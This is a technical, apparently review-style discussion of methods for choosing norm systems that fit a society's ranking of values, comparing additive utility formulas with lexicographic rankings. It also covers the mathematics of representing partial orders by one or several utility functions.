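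Serramia (2018), in *Ethics in norm decision making*, a short paper on work in progress, gives one reason for replacing this version: a yes-or-no list can't show that permission to cut down a large forest harms ecology more than permission to build on a park. The full 2018 method of Serramia and colleagues, which accepts a partial order and support rates, uses a different rule:

u(v) = r(v) + the sum of the utilities of the values *immediately* less preferred than v

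Here r(v) is a random number greater than 0 and at most 1, drawn separately for each value. This randomness makes it very unlikely that two different sets of values have the same total utility. In the table, every r(v) is 1 to make the formulas easier to compare. The diamond is the city's original order, which leaves privacy and fairness unranked.

| Value | Chain, 2017 rule | Chain, 2018 rule | Diamond, 2018 rule |
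|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Privacy | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fairness | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Convenience | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules give a value a higher utility than any value it outranks. A higher utility implies that one value outranks another only under the 2017 rule, because the 2018 rule also gives different utilities to two values when neither outranks the other, and which of them gets the higher utility depends partly on chance.

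The 2018 rule does not generalise the 2017 rule, since the two give different utilities to the same chain, and the difference affects decisions. Of the 120 pairs of taxi policies that promote different sets of the four values, a linear order leaves ten undecided, such as safety alone against privacy and fairness together. Under the 2017 utilities, the policy that promotes the most important value on which the two differ wins in all ten. For example, safety alone scores 8, and the other three values together score 7. Under the 2018 utilities, such policies win in only two of the ten pairs, tie in five and lose in three, including the pair where safety alone scores 4 and privacy and fairness together score 5. Random numbers would break the ties, but differently from one run to the next.

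### From values to sets of norms

A norm's utility is then the sum, over all values, of the norm's support rate for each value times that value's utility. In the 2017 version, every rate is 1 or 0, so a norm's utility is the total utility of the values it promotes.

Suppose a rule that requires cameras in every taxi has a rate of 0.6 for safety and −0.8 for privacy. With the diamond's utilities, it scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4. A second rule, which requires taxis to serve every district, has a rate of 0.9 for fairness and −0.3 for convenience, so it scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.5. The utility of a norm system is the sum of the utilities of its norms, so the two rules together score 2.9.

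Every norm system now has a score, so a program can compare any two. The city started with a partial order over four values and now has a complete ranking of the norm systems it might adopt.

Serramia and colleagues prove that their scores are *responsive*, meaning that replacing one norm in a system with a better one improves the system. The two systems share all their other norms, so their scores differ by exactly the difference between the scores of the two exchanged norms. The lemma therefore holds for any utilities, including ones that reverse the city's order. It also counts a norm as better when its utility is higher, so it can't show that the utilities rank norms correctly. For example, on the chain, a norm that promotes privacy and fairness scores 5 and a norm that promotes safety scores 4. Replacing the second with the first counts as an improvement, although the city never said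 it was.

### The linear program

With 500 candidate norms there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible norm systems, far too many to score one by one. Both papers therefore state the choice as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which fast commercial solvers exist. Each norm nᵢ has a variable xᵢ that is 1 if the regulator adopts the norm and 0 if not. (Strictly, this makes it an integer program, which is harder to solve than one whose variables can take fractional values.)

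The program encodes soundness as a list of inequalities. For example, xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 prevents it from adopting two mutually exclusive norms. The total cost of the adopted norms must also stay within a budget b.

The program then maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

- representation, which measures how many of the candidate norms the chosen ones cover, divided by a maximum;
- savings, which are 1 minus the share of the budget spent, or 0 if the program adopts no norms;
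- value support, which is the total utility of the chosen norms divided by V_max, the total utility of *all* candidate norms.

The regulator picks the three weights, which must add up to 1.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, but an ordinary desktop processor could handle the cases tested in 2018. With randomly assigned values, the median solving time was 1.67 seconds for 500 norms, 6.82 seconds for 1,000 and 227 seconds for 5,000. Without values, the median for 5,000 norms was still 199 seconds. When 80 per cent of the norms supported the least preferred values, the problem was slightly easier than without values, because the solver could discard those norms early. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method for the French website Parlement et Citoyens, where 11 public consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017.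 The method would be fast enough for that use, although the scores might be an obstacle.

### The five-norm example

The 2018 paper illustrates the method with a smaller version of the border example, which numbers its norms differently from the seven-norm version. Norm n1 permits everyone to cross, n2 obliges everyone to register a passport, and n3 obliges everyone to fill in a form. Norm n4 obliges only locals to fill in the form, and n5 obliges only visitors to do so. Norm n1 is mutually exclusive with n2 and n3 but compatible with n4 and n5.

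As before, the society prefers free movement to safety, n1 has a rate of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and the other four norms have the opposite rates. Value support is the only criterion. With utilities of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, n1 scores 2 − 1 = 1, and each of the others scores 1 − 2 = −1.

| Norm system | Score with demotion | Score if demotion is ignored |
|---|---|---|
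| n1 | 1 | 2 |
| n1 with n4 or n5 | 0 | 3 |
| no norms | 0 | 0 |
| any one of n2 to n5 | −1 | 1 |
| n2 with n4 or n5 | −2 | 2 |

These are all the sound systems. The two solutions that Serramia and colleagues report, {n1, n4} and {n1, n5}, are best only in the right-hand column. The random numbers can't explain the difference, because although they change the utilities, n1 always scores r(free movement) and every other norm scores minus that amount, so {n1} is best in every run.

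The formula for the linear program gives a third answer. The five norms have a total utility of 1 − 4 = −3, so V_max is negative, and dividing by it reverses the ranking. {n1} scores −1/3, the two reported solutions score 0, and n2 with n4 or n5 scores 2/3. A solver using this exact formula would therefore choose passport registration with one of the narrower form rules, which is the worst option for a society that puts free movement first. The most likely explanation for the published result is that the group ran the example with promotion only, as in 2017.

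Dividing by the sum of the *absolute* utilities would fix the sign but not a second defect, which appears even when every norm has a positive utility. Suppose the city must choose between two exclusive norms and gives savings and value support equal weight. Norm A has a utility of 6 and costs 5, norm B has a utility of 3 and costs 2, and the budget is 10. V_max is 9, and A wins by 0.583 to 0.567. Somebody then proposes norm C, with a utility of 3 and a cost of 12. The city can't afford it, but it raises V_max to 12, which shrinks the value term for the other two norms. B now wins by 0.525 to 0.500. Anyone who can submit proposals could use this to change the result, which is a serious weakness for a public consultation. Fixing V_max before the proposals arrive would prevent this.

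### How the shape of the order affects the utilities

On the diamond, safety's utility of 5 consists of 1 for safety itself, 2 for privacy and 2 for fairness. Privacy and fairness each include 1 for convenience, so the formula counts convenience twice. In general, it counts a lower value once for every path that leads down to it.

One benefit of the double counting is that each value has a higher utility than all of its immediate inferiors combined, so safety beats privacy and fairness by 5 to 4. If the formula counted each lower value only once, safety would have a utility of 4 and the result would be a tie.

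But the number of paths depends on how many pairs the city has left unranked, which has little to do with importance. Suppose a city has eight values in four layers of two. Each value outranks everything in the layers below, but the two values within a layer are unranked relative to each other. With every random number set to 1, the utilities from the bottom layer up are 1, 3, 7 and 15. If the city then ranks the two values in each layer, all eight form a chain and the highest utility falls from 15 to 8. The top value loses nearly half its weight relative to the bottom one, although the city has only added comparisons within layers.

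The same thing happens in the four-value example, where it reverses a decision. While privacy and fairness are unranked, a policy that promotes only safety beats one that promotes both of them, whatever the random numbers are. Once the city ranks privacy above fairness, the safety policy wins only if safety's random number is greater than those of fairness and convenience combined, which happens one time in six if the numbers are drawn uniformly. The new comparison doesn't involve safety, so it is hard to see why it should count against safety. The camera rule's score also falls, from 1.4 on the diamond to 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 on the chain.

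An isolated value, which the city has not ranked against any other, has the opposite problem. No value ranks below it, so its utility is only its own random number. In the 2018 paper's example, v1 outranks v4, v4 outranks v3, and v2 is isolated. The utility of v1 is the sum of three random numbers, so v2 scores higher than v1 only if its single number exceeds that sum. If the numbers are drawn uniformly, v2 comes first in an average of 1 out of 24 runs, second in 3, third in 8 and last in 12.

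A regulator who leaves a value unranked hasn't said that it is unimportant. If the four possible positions were equally likely, v2 would come first in a quarter of the runs. It also comes first less often as the chain gets longer, about once in 40 million runs against a chain of ten values. So a value the regulator considers incommensurable with all the others will almost never influence the result much, unless many norms promote it.

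Partly ranked values are also affected. In the city's five-value order, fairness is unranked against both privacy and data security. Fairness gets a higher utility than privacy half the time, but a higher utility than data security only one time in six, because data security has privacy below it. A regulator could raise a value's utility by listing more minor values underneath it. Suppose privacy outranks only convenience, while fairness outranks punctuality, comfort and low fares. If every random number is 1, privacy has a utility of 2 and fairness has 4, although neither is ranked above the other.

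Drawing one of the partial order's linear extensions uniformly at random would remove the bias against isolated values. The regulator would still have to decide what number to assign to each value in that extension.

### Adding ordinal numbers

The utilities respect the order of the values, but the method also adds them, which treats their sizes as meaningful. In the border example with seven norms, the country ranks free movement above safety and chooses between one norm that promotes free movement and a bundle of three that promote safety. With utilities of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, which both formulas give when the random numbers are 1, the safety bundle is chosen because it totals 3 against 2. If the utilities are 4 and 1, which represent the same order equally well, the free movement norm is chosen instead. Any ratio above 1 fits the order, but the choice changes when the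 ratio passes 3.

Under the 2018 formula, the ratio is random. It equals 1 plus r(free movement)/r(safety), so with uniform draws the safety bundle wins with probability 3/4 and free crossing wins otherwise. A country could run the same software twice on the same inputs and get opposite border policies.

Serramia and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2020, using the 3 to 2 result to argue that the earlier method favours values that many norms support. Their calculation leaves out demotion, however, which can reverse the result. If each safety norm had a rate of −0.2 for free movement, each would score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the three together would score 1.8, which is less than 2. The criticism therefore applies mainly to norms that promote a lesser value while barely demoting a greater one.

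Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, call these "mediocre" norms and argue that enough of them can always outweigh a single useful one. They attribute this to the nature of utilities and conclude that researchers should avoid utilities in other value-alignment problems too. That conclusion seems too broad, because once the candidate norms are known, one can set a higher value's utility so high that no combination of the lesser norms outweighs it. Their own lexicographic method can be written as a sum of such weights. The problem comes from utility formulas that ignore how many norms promote each value.

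Serramia and colleagues (2020) also describe the safety bundle as contrary to the country's preferences, but this is debatable, because the country only ranked free movement above safety. Many people with that ranking would still accept a passport check, a security check and a customs form if these prevented enough harm. The ranking doesn't establish whether safety can ever outweigh free movement, so a rule that either allows or forbids this goes beyond the ranking.

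Support rates don't remove the difficulty. In the 2023 example of an agent that finds garbage in its path, civility outranks timeliness and the regulator can adopt at most one of three norms. Suppose timeliness has utility 1 and civility has utility w, where w can be any number above 1.

| Norm | Score | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| must clean up garbage in the way | 0.4w − 0.5 | 0.3 |
| must clean up all garbage in sight | 0.5w − 1 | 0 |
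| may kick garbage aside | 1 − w | −1 |

The same order and support rates can justify three different policies, depending on w. Serramia and colleagues use w = 2 and recommend the first norm, which remains the best choice for any w between 1.25 and 5. Below 1.25, all three norms have negative scores, so the regulator should adopt none of them. Above 5, the duty to clean up everything is the best choice.

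In his dissertation, Serramia Amoros recommends the numerical approach to decision-makers who can quantify how much each norm supports each value. This example suggests that they need to quantify more than these support rates, because the regulator supplied all of them and the answer still depended on w, which came from a formula.

### Later weights and what they measure

Serramia and colleagues drop partial orders in their 2023 paper because these would require arbitrary assumptions about unrelated values. They use a weak order instead and give tied values the same utility, which is 1 plus the sum of the utilities of all lower classes, counting each class once. If the city decided that privacy and fairness tie, convenience would get 1, privacy and fairness 2 each, and safety 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Safety would then tie with privacy and fairness together. If a third value joined their class, safety's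 utility would stay at 4, but the three tied values would total 6. They offer this formula only as an example and state that no universal one exists.

For their own survey data, they instead weight each value by the share of respondents who hold it. In Sweden, 31 per cent consider religion important, so religion gets a weight of 0.31 and permissiveness gets 0.69. The support rate for adoption by homosexual couples is 0.44 among religious Swedes and 0.61 among the others, so permitting adoption scores 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56.

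These weights are actual quantities, so multiplying and adding them is legitimate, but the result no longer depends on a value order. Each group's average judgment, weighted by the group's share of the population, adds up to the average judgment of the whole population, so the score of 0.56 is the average Swedish opinion of adoption by homosexual couples, on a scale from −1 to 1. Dividing the respondents by age or height instead of religion would have given the same number.

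## Ranking sets of norms lexicographically

Weighting each value by the share of people who hold it makes the sums meaningful, but it doesn't use the order of the values. An earlier method, from Serramia and colleagues in 2020, uses that order and requires no numbers from the regulator. It needs only a ranking of the values, which may contain ties, and a list of the values that each norm promotes. It ranks norm systems roughly as a dictionary orders words, by the first letter that differs.

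### From values to single norms

The country that ranks free movement above safety has seven candidate norms for its airport borders. The first step is to replace each value with the set of norms that promote it. Only n1 promotes free movement, and n2 to n7 all promote safety, so {n1} outranks {n2, …, n7}.

The second step turns this ranking of sets into a ranking of single norms. It uses lex-cel, short for "lexicographic excellence", which Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti published in 2019. Lex-cel sorts all possible sets into classes, best first, and counts how many sets in each class contain a given norm. Here {n1} is the best class and {n2, …, n7} the second. The value ranking says nothing about the other 126 norm systems, so Serramia and colleagues put them all into a third class at the bottom. Each norm belongs to 64 of the 128 systems, which gives these counts:

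- n1: (1, 0, 63)
- each of n2 to n7: (0, 1, 63)

The first count already differs, so n1 outranks the other six norms, and those six tie.

A property of lex-cel justifies putting 126 systems at the bottom, even though the choice looks arbitrary. Rearranging the sets in the worst class never changes a strict ranking of two norms, so n1 would still rank above the rest. Ties can change, however. If the regulator had moved {n5} to the top of the bottom class, n5 would have outranked n6. The six-way tie therefore partly reflects missing information, as a gap in a value order may, but we treat it as a real tie in later steps.

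The first step also goes wrong when the same norms promote two different values. Suppose a city ranks safety above privacy and privacy above convenience. Of its two candidate norms, a promotes safety and convenience, and b promotes privacy. The sets for safety and convenience are then both {a}, and the set for privacy is {b}. {a} ranks at least as high as {b} because safety outranks privacy, and {b} ranks at least as high as {a} because privacy outranks convenience. The two norms tie, although only a promotes the top value.

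*On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the method that avoids this. It counts how many values of each rank a norm promotes, without using the sets. Norm a gets (1, 0, 1) and norm b gets (0, 1, 0), so a comes first.

### From single norms to norm systems

The third step, anti-lex-cel, extends the ranking of norms to a ranking of all norm systems. At the border, the norms form two classes, with n1 alone ranked above n2 to n7. Anti-lex-cel counts how many members of a norm system fall into each class and compares the counts from the best class down.

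| Norm system | Counts | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| n1, n2, n4 | (1, 2) | no |
| n1 | (1, 0) | yes |
| n2, n4, n5 | (0, 3) | yes |
| n3, n4, n5 | (0, 3) | yes |

The table lists the systems from best to worst, with the last two tied. The full ranking has 63 systems above {n1}, but each combines n1 with a norm that excludes it, so none is sound. This makes {n1} the best system the country can enact.

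When safety is ranked first, its count moves to first place, so a bundle of three safety norms has (3, 0) and {n1} has (0, 1). Serramia and colleagues give {n2, n4, n5} and {n3, n4, n5} as the solutions. But replacing n5 with n6 or n7 doesn't change the counts, so all six of the largest sound systems tie. The method therefore ranks a customs form for everyone, a form only for foreigners and a form only for locals equally, though few real regulators would.

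If the two values tie, all seven norms form a single class and only the number of norms in a system matters. The same six bundles then beat free crossing by three norms to one. A country that cares equally about both values therefore gives up free movement only because more of the compatible norms concern safety.

### The axioms behind the ranking

Serramia and colleagues designed anti-lex-cel to satisfy two axioms.

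- Order dominance: a single norm ranks at least as high as any set of norms that are all strictly less preferred than it.
- Size dominance: adding a norm to a system never makes the system rank lower.

Both conditions are fairly weak, because a ranking in which all norm systems tie would satisfy them. They therefore can't be the whole reason for choosing anti-lex-cel. In 2021, Serramia and colleagues replaced them with four axioms that only anti-lex-cel satisfies.

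1. Simple dominance: if one norm is strictly better than another, the system containing only the first is strictly better than the system containing only the second.
2. Neutrality: renaming the norms changes nothing.
3. Size monotonicity: if S is at least as good as T, then S with extra norms is strictly better than T.
4. Independence of the worst elements: if S is strictly better than T, it stays strictly better when T gains norms that are each worse than everything in S.

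They also prove that none of the four is redundant. Their counterexample for the fourth is a rule that ranks systems by size and uses the ranking of norms only to compare single norms.

Adding up utilities also satisfies the first three axioms, provided that all utilities are positive, tied norms have equal utilities and better norms have higher ones. The disagreement with the additive method is therefore about the fourth axiom. In the border example, {n1} is strictly better than {n2}. Under the fourth axiom, adding n4 and n5 to {n2} can't change this, because each of them is also worse than n1. If someone thinks that an identity check, a security check and a customs form could together justify closing a border, even though none of them would alone, they must reject this axiom but can keep the other three.

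The 2021 paper proves that if no two norms tie, anti-lex-cel gives the same ranking as a rule that Walter Bossert and colleagues had already studied. Anti-lex-cel adds a way to handle ties, which are common when values are recorded as a yes-or-no list.

### Turning the ranking into a score

Serramia and colleagues also give each norm a weight, so that a standard solver can look for the sound system with the highest total. A norm's weight is 1 plus the combined weight of *all* candidate norms in lower classes. Writing mⱼ for the number of norms in class j, with class 1 the best, the weight of a norm in class i is

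wᵢ = 1 + the sum of mⱼ × wⱼ over all classes j below i

and the alignment of a norm system is the sum of its members' weights. The paper proves that one system ranks at least as high as another exactly when its alignment is at least as large.

At the border, each safety norm weighs 1 and n1 weighs 1 + 6 = 7, so the solver maximises

7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

where each x is 1 if the country adopts the norm and 0 if not. Under the soundness constraints, the best it can do is 7, with {n1}. The best safety bundles reach 3. (The published calculation multiplies by the size of the wrong class, which would make the weight 42, but the objective itself is correct.)

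The weights have a simpler form. Going up one class adds the total weight of the class below, so wᵢ = wᵢ₊₁ + mᵢ₊₁wᵢ₊₁ = (mᵢ₊₁ + 1)wᵢ₊₁. The bottom weight is 1, so the weight of any class is the product of (mⱼ + 1) over all lower classes j, where mⱼ is the size of class j. Clock time works the same way. At most 59 minutes and 59 seconds can be left over, so an hour is worth 60 × 60 seconds, one second more than that maximum.

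The weights are products that grow quickly with the number of classes. With ten classes of ten norms, a norm in the top class weighs 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion. Ten classes is not many, because norms are classed by the full list of values they promote, and just four values ranked without ties allow 15 lists. Large weights can make a solver miss the best system, because solvers commonly stop once they are within 0.01 per cent of the best possible score. In the ten-class example, if the best system contains a top-class norm, this tolerance exceeds the weight of any norm in the six lowest classes, so the solver could leave out a norm it should have adopted.

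One easy remedy is to replace the size of each class with the largest number of its norms that a sound system can contain. That number is 3 for the safety norms, so n1 would need a weight of only 4. Another easy remedy is to solve the problem once per class, starting by finding the largest possible number of top-class norms, then fixing that number and moving to the next class.

### Should many lesser gains ever outweigh a greater one?

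Strict priority has some practical advantages. The same inputs always give the same ranking, which is not guaranteed for utilities with a random component. Nobody can defeat a norm for the top value by submitting many minor proposals to a public consultation. In the 2021 version, a new proposal changes the weights but never the order of two existing norm systems. Serramia Amoros defends the approach by arguing that a regulator should select the best norms even if this means selecting fewer.

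Serramia and colleagues are more cautious in 2021. They say the method rewards excellence, which suits prizes, scholarships and admissions, and that whether it applies depends strongly on the context. Whoever applies it should ask the decision-maker whether good performance on one criterion may compensate for bad performance on another. Serramia and colleagues leave methods that allow such compensation for future work.

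For laws and regulations, refusing to allow any compensation seems hard to defend in general. A country that considers free movement slightly more important than safety gets the same answer as one that considers it incomparably more important. If there were a thousand safety norms, each of which would prevent a serious attack, n1 would get a weight of 1,001 and outweigh all of them together. The case for strict priority is better when the top value works as a constraint, for example when a hospital refuses to trade patients' consent for any amount of convenience. That refusal is additional information, which a ranking of consent above convenience does not contain.

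The method doesn't consistently prioritize the top value. Suppose a city ranks safety above convenience and must choose between two packages. One contains a single norm that promotes both values, and the other contains twenty norms that promote only safety. The single norm has the better list, so it belongs to a higher class than the other twenty. The packages therefore have counts of (1, 0) and (0, 20), and the first package wins. A small benefit to convenience outweighs nineteen additional norms for safety, even though the city ranks safety higher.

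This result follows from order dominance, which gives priority to the better *norm*. A rule could avoid it by counting the norms in each package that promote safety and comparing convenience only if those counts are equal. The twenty norms would then win by 20 to 1. This rule would still give safety strict priority over convenience, but it would violate order dominance.

### When a norm also does harm

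The 2020 method treats every candidate norm as beneficial, so it keeps adding norms as long as the set remains sound. Serramia Amoros illustrates the danger with a hospital that ranks the right to life above austerity. The hospital's four candidate norms are to admit everyone, admit the young, deny everyone and deny the elderly. The first two promote the right to life and the last two promote austerity.

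Admitting the young is compatible with denying the elderly, and together they have counts of (1, 1), while admitting everyone has counts of (1, 0). The method therefore ranks the pair higher, so the hospital should turn the elderly away for the sake of the less important value. Denying them care demotes the right to life, but the lists can't record that demotion.

The dissertation's remedy is a graded version called multi-criteria lex-cel. The regulator labels how each norm affects each value, using labels such as high promotion, promotion, neutral, demotion and high demotion. For each class of tied values, starting with the most important, the method subtracts the number of high demotions from the number of high promotions, then does the same for the milder labels. Of two norms, the better one has the higher result at the first point where their results differ. The method also compares every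 norm with an imaginary norm that is neutral to all values, and discards any that rank below it. Both denials strongly demote the right to life, so they are discarded, and the hospital admits everyone.

Serramia Amoros uses the same case to argue against numerical utilities. With a utility of 2 for the right to life and 1 for austerity, admitting only the young scores 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2, and admitting everyone scores 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The numerical method therefore leaves the elderly without a rule. But if the right to life has a utility of 3, admitting everyone scores 2 and admitting only the young scores 1.9, so the example is better evidence against a utility of 2 than against adding utilities.

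Labels don't weaken the priority between values. An extremely expensive measure that only mildly promotes the right to life still ranks above the neutral norm, so the hospital would adopt it if it were compatible with the other norms. The ranking doesn't include a budget, so the regulator would have to add one as a constraint on which norm systems are feasible, which the 2021 paper allows.

### The need for a complete ranking

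Neither the 2021 paper nor the dissertation extends the method to partial orders. Serramia and colleagues define partial orders in their background section but require a complete ranking as input. Serramia Amoros rejects partial orders for the same reason given in the 2023 paper on support rates. The dissertation proposes further work on obtaining a ranking, through online debates or by learning from behaviour, and on merging many people's rankings into one.

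Merging may not produce the single ranking the method needs. Serramia Amoros mentions Kemeny's rule as one option, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's own. The distance between two rankings without ties is the number of pairs they order differently. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose majority votes formed a cycle, each resident's own ranking has a total distance of 4, and the other three possible rankings have a total of 5. The rule therefore gives three tied rankings, each with a different value first, and the choice among them matters a great deal because priority is strict.

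If privacy and fairness are unranked, the method stops when it reaches them, because nothing determines which of their counts to compare first. A program could rank the norm systems under each of the two linear extensions of the city's original order and keep only the comparisons on which the two agree. If each norm promotes a single value, a privacy norm with a fairness norm beats a privacy norm with a convenience norm under both extensions. Two privacy norms beat one privacy norm and one fairness norm if privacy ranks above fairness, but lose if fairness ranks above privacy, so that pair stays unranked. This approach leaves privacy and fairness unranked, as in the city's order, but sometimes leaves several norm systems undefeated. It also becomes slow for orders with many gaps, since ten values with no comparisons among them have more than 3.6 million linear extensions.

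## Representing a partial order by one utility function or by several

Ten unranked values have more than 3.6 million linear extensions, but a program can store the order with two of those extensions, though not with one. Researchers in mathematical economics have explained why by working out how much of an incomplete order a single utility function can preserve and how many functions it takes to preserve all of it.

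### What one function can preserve

A finite ranking has an exact utility function, but an order with an unranked pair does not. The most a single function can do for such an order is respect the comparisons that exist:

- if x strictly outranks y, then u(x) > u(y);
- if x and y tie, then u(x) = u(y).

Economists call such a function a Richter–Peleg utility, after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg. A plainer name is a *one-way* utility, because the value order implies the order of the numbers but not the reverse. If privacy has a higher number than fairness, privacy may outrank fairness or the two may be unranked.

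Every preorder on a finite set has a one-way utility. As with rankings earlier, we can give each value the number of values it is at least as important as. If x strictly outranks y, then by transitivity x counts every value that y counts. It also counts itself, which y does not count, so its number is higher. In the city's original order, safety gets 4, convenience gets 1, and privacy and fairness get 2 each, although the city never declared them tied. The preference utilities in the 2017 and 2018 formulas are also one-way utilities once coin flips have removed any ties.

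Another approach is to extend the partial order to a total order and then assign utilities that match it. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order has such an extension, called a linear extension. For a finite set, we can build one by choosing an unranked pair x and y, putting x above y, adding every comparison that transitivity then requires, and repeating until every pair is ranked. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would require existing comparisons that already ranked y above x.

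Szpilrajn's theorem also covers infinite sets. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) infers from it that every incomplete preference has at least one utility function that represents it. This is true of one-way utilities on a finite list of values, but it fails in general, as Debreu's example below shows.

A one-way utility loses a lot of information. The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit 40 different partial orders of the same four values, from a full chain to an order with no comparisons. Someone who sees only these utilities can't tell which of the 40 orders the city holds.

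One-way utilities are still useful for optimisation. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon point out in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (2015) that an option with the highest one-way utility is maximal, meaning that no available option outranks it, because any option that did would have a higher utility. But there may be other maximal options with lower utility, which a program that maximises only this function would miss.

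### A complete order with no utility function

Even a complete order may have no utility function if the set is infinite. The standard example comes from the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose each taxi policy has a safety level and a privacy level, each of which can be any real number from 0 to 1. The city ranks policies lexicographically, which means it prefers the safer of two policies and, if they are equally safe, the more private one. Write (s, p) for a policy with safety s and privacy p, and suppose that some function u represents this order.

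1. For every degree of safety s, the policy (s, 1) outranks (s, 0). So u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0), and there is an interval between the two numbers.
2. Every such interval contains a fraction. Pick one and call it q(s).
3. If s is greater than t, then (s, 0) outranks (t, 1), so the whole interval for s lies above the interval for t. Therefore q(s) is greater than q(t).
4. Each degree of safety now has a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, since one can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on but can't do this for the real numbers. So u can't exist.

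The proof uses only strict comparisons, so it rules out one-way utilities as well. Szpilrajn's theorem, which extends a partial order to a linear one, doesn't help because the order is already linear.

The difficulty is milder for software. If the city records both degrees in whole hundredths, it can multiply the hundredths of safety by 101 and add the hundredths of privacy. Privacy then adds at most 100, too little to offset one hundredth of safety. Because computers store numbers with finite precision, a utility of this kind always exists, but it may need twice as many digits as either degree. The lexicographic method for norms uses large weights for the same reason.

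### Using several functions

A multi-utility representation is a set of functions such that x ⪰ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for *every* function u in the set. The smallest such set for the city's order has two functions.

| Value | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | 4 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 |
| Convenience | 1 | 1 |

The functions order five of the six pairs the same way and order privacy and fairness in opposite ways, so together they recover the city's order exactly. Each column represents one of that order's two linear extensions. A set of functions can also distinguish a tie from incomparability. Two values tie if they have the same number in every column, and they are incomparable if the first is higher in one column and the second is higher in another.

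Efe Ok developed the idea for incomplete preferences in economics. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) proved that continuous and nearly continuous functions can represent preferences that are "not too incomplete". *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) found that the requirements for representing preferences with a set of utility functions are surprisingly weak unless the set has to be finite.

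If the utility functions need not be continuous, a set of them can represent any preorder. For each value z, define a function that is 1 for every x at least as important as z (x ⪰ z) and 0 for everything else. If x ⪰ y, then by transitivity x ⪰ z whenever y ⪰ z, so no function gives x a lower number than y. If x ⪰ y doesn't hold, the function for z = y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. These functions therefore represent the order, and n values need at most n functions.

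Conversely, *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) notes that only preorders have a multi-utility representation. Comparing numbers is transitive, so comparing them on several functions at once is transitive too. No set of utility functions can therefore represent the cyclic majority of Ana, Ben and Cleo or the intransitive ties between survey scores.

A designer should be careful about using one function from the set on its own. The function for z = privacy gives 1 to safety and privacy and 0 to the other two values, so privacy ties with safety for the maximum even though safety outranks privacy. The columns of the table don't have this defect, because each is a one-way utility. Alcantud and colleagues prove that a preorder has a representation consisting only of one-way utilities exactly when it has at least one such utility. Their proof adds positive multiples of that utility to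 each of the other functions. For example, adding a tenth of the numbers 4, 2, 2 and 1 to the function for privacy gives 1.4 for safety, 1.2 for privacy, 0.2 for fairness and 0.1 for convenience, which puts safety above privacy.

When options vary continuously, this repair can require infinitely many functions. Suppose one policy ranks at least as high as another exactly when it has at least as much privacy and at least as much fairness. The degrees of privacy and fairness together represent this order, but neither is a one-way utility, because a policy can become strictly better by gaining in one while the other stays the same. Any weighted average of the two with positive weights is a one-way utility, but finitely many such averages can't represent the order. A policy with much more privacy and very slightly less fairness than another would score higher on all of them, even though the order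 ranks neither policy above the other. Alcantud and colleagues prove that no finite set of continuous one-way utilities can represent an incomplete order on a connected space of options.

### How many linear orders are needed

Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller defined the *dimension* of a partial order in 1941 as the smallest number of linear orders whose shared comparisons are exactly those of the partial order. The city's order has dimension 2, and so does the city's five-value order, in which fairness is unranked against both data security and privacy. The five-value order has three linear extensions, but two are enough, one with fairness just above both of those values and one with fairness just below both. For ten values with no comparisons, any linear order and its reverse are enough.

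Allowing ties doesn't reduce the number of functions needed to represent a finite partial order. Breaking a function's ties in agreement with any linear extension of the order turns the function into a linear extension, without adding any comparison on which all the functions agree.

Some partial orders need more than two linear orders to represent them. Suppose there are three upper values, A, B and C, and three lower values, a, b and c. Each upper value is unranked against its partner, the lower value with the same letter, and outranks the other two. Because partners are unranked, the representation must include, for each lower value, a linear order that puts it above its partner. A single linear order can do this for only one pair. If it puts a above A, then it also puts a above b and c, because A outranks both. B and C outrank a, so they are also above b and c. This partial order therefore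 has dimension 3.

For four or more values, the dimension is never more than half the number of values. A program can quickly check whether the dimension is at most 2, but checking for 3 or any higher number is NP-complete. No known algorithm is therefore fast in every case, though this hardly matters for a short list of values.

On infinite sets, the dimension can be much smaller than the number of utility functions needed. Debreu's lexicographic order is linear, so its dimension is 1. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) notes that a complete preference can have a multi-utility representation even when it has no utility function, and the construction with zeros and ones gives one for Debreu's order. That construction uses a function for each of the uncountably many policies, and no countable list would be enough. If a countable list were enough, we could scale its functions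 to lie between 0 and 1, halve the first, quarter the second and so on, and add them up. The sum would be a one-way utility, which Debreu's order doesn't have. *The infinite information gap between mathematical and physical representations* (2022) likewise describes a partial order with finite dimension that needs uncountably many real-valued functions.

Two linear extensions can be enough to recover an order of values but not the comparisons it supports between *sets* of values or norms. Suppose a city leaves safety, privacy and fairness entirely unranked, and a program stores this order as two lists, safety-privacy-fairness and its reverse. One package contains a safety norm and a fairness norm, and another contains a single privacy norm. The first package ranks higher lexicographically under both lists because it includes a norm for the top value. It ranks lower under a third linear extension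 that puts privacy first. A program that compares norm systems under only two extensions can therefore report that all the extensions agree when they don't.

### Preferences over risky options

The functions so far carry only ordinal information. When choices involve risk, the sizes of the differences between utilities matter too. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, suggested that dropping completeness might lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They considered this concept less satisfactory and didn't develop it.

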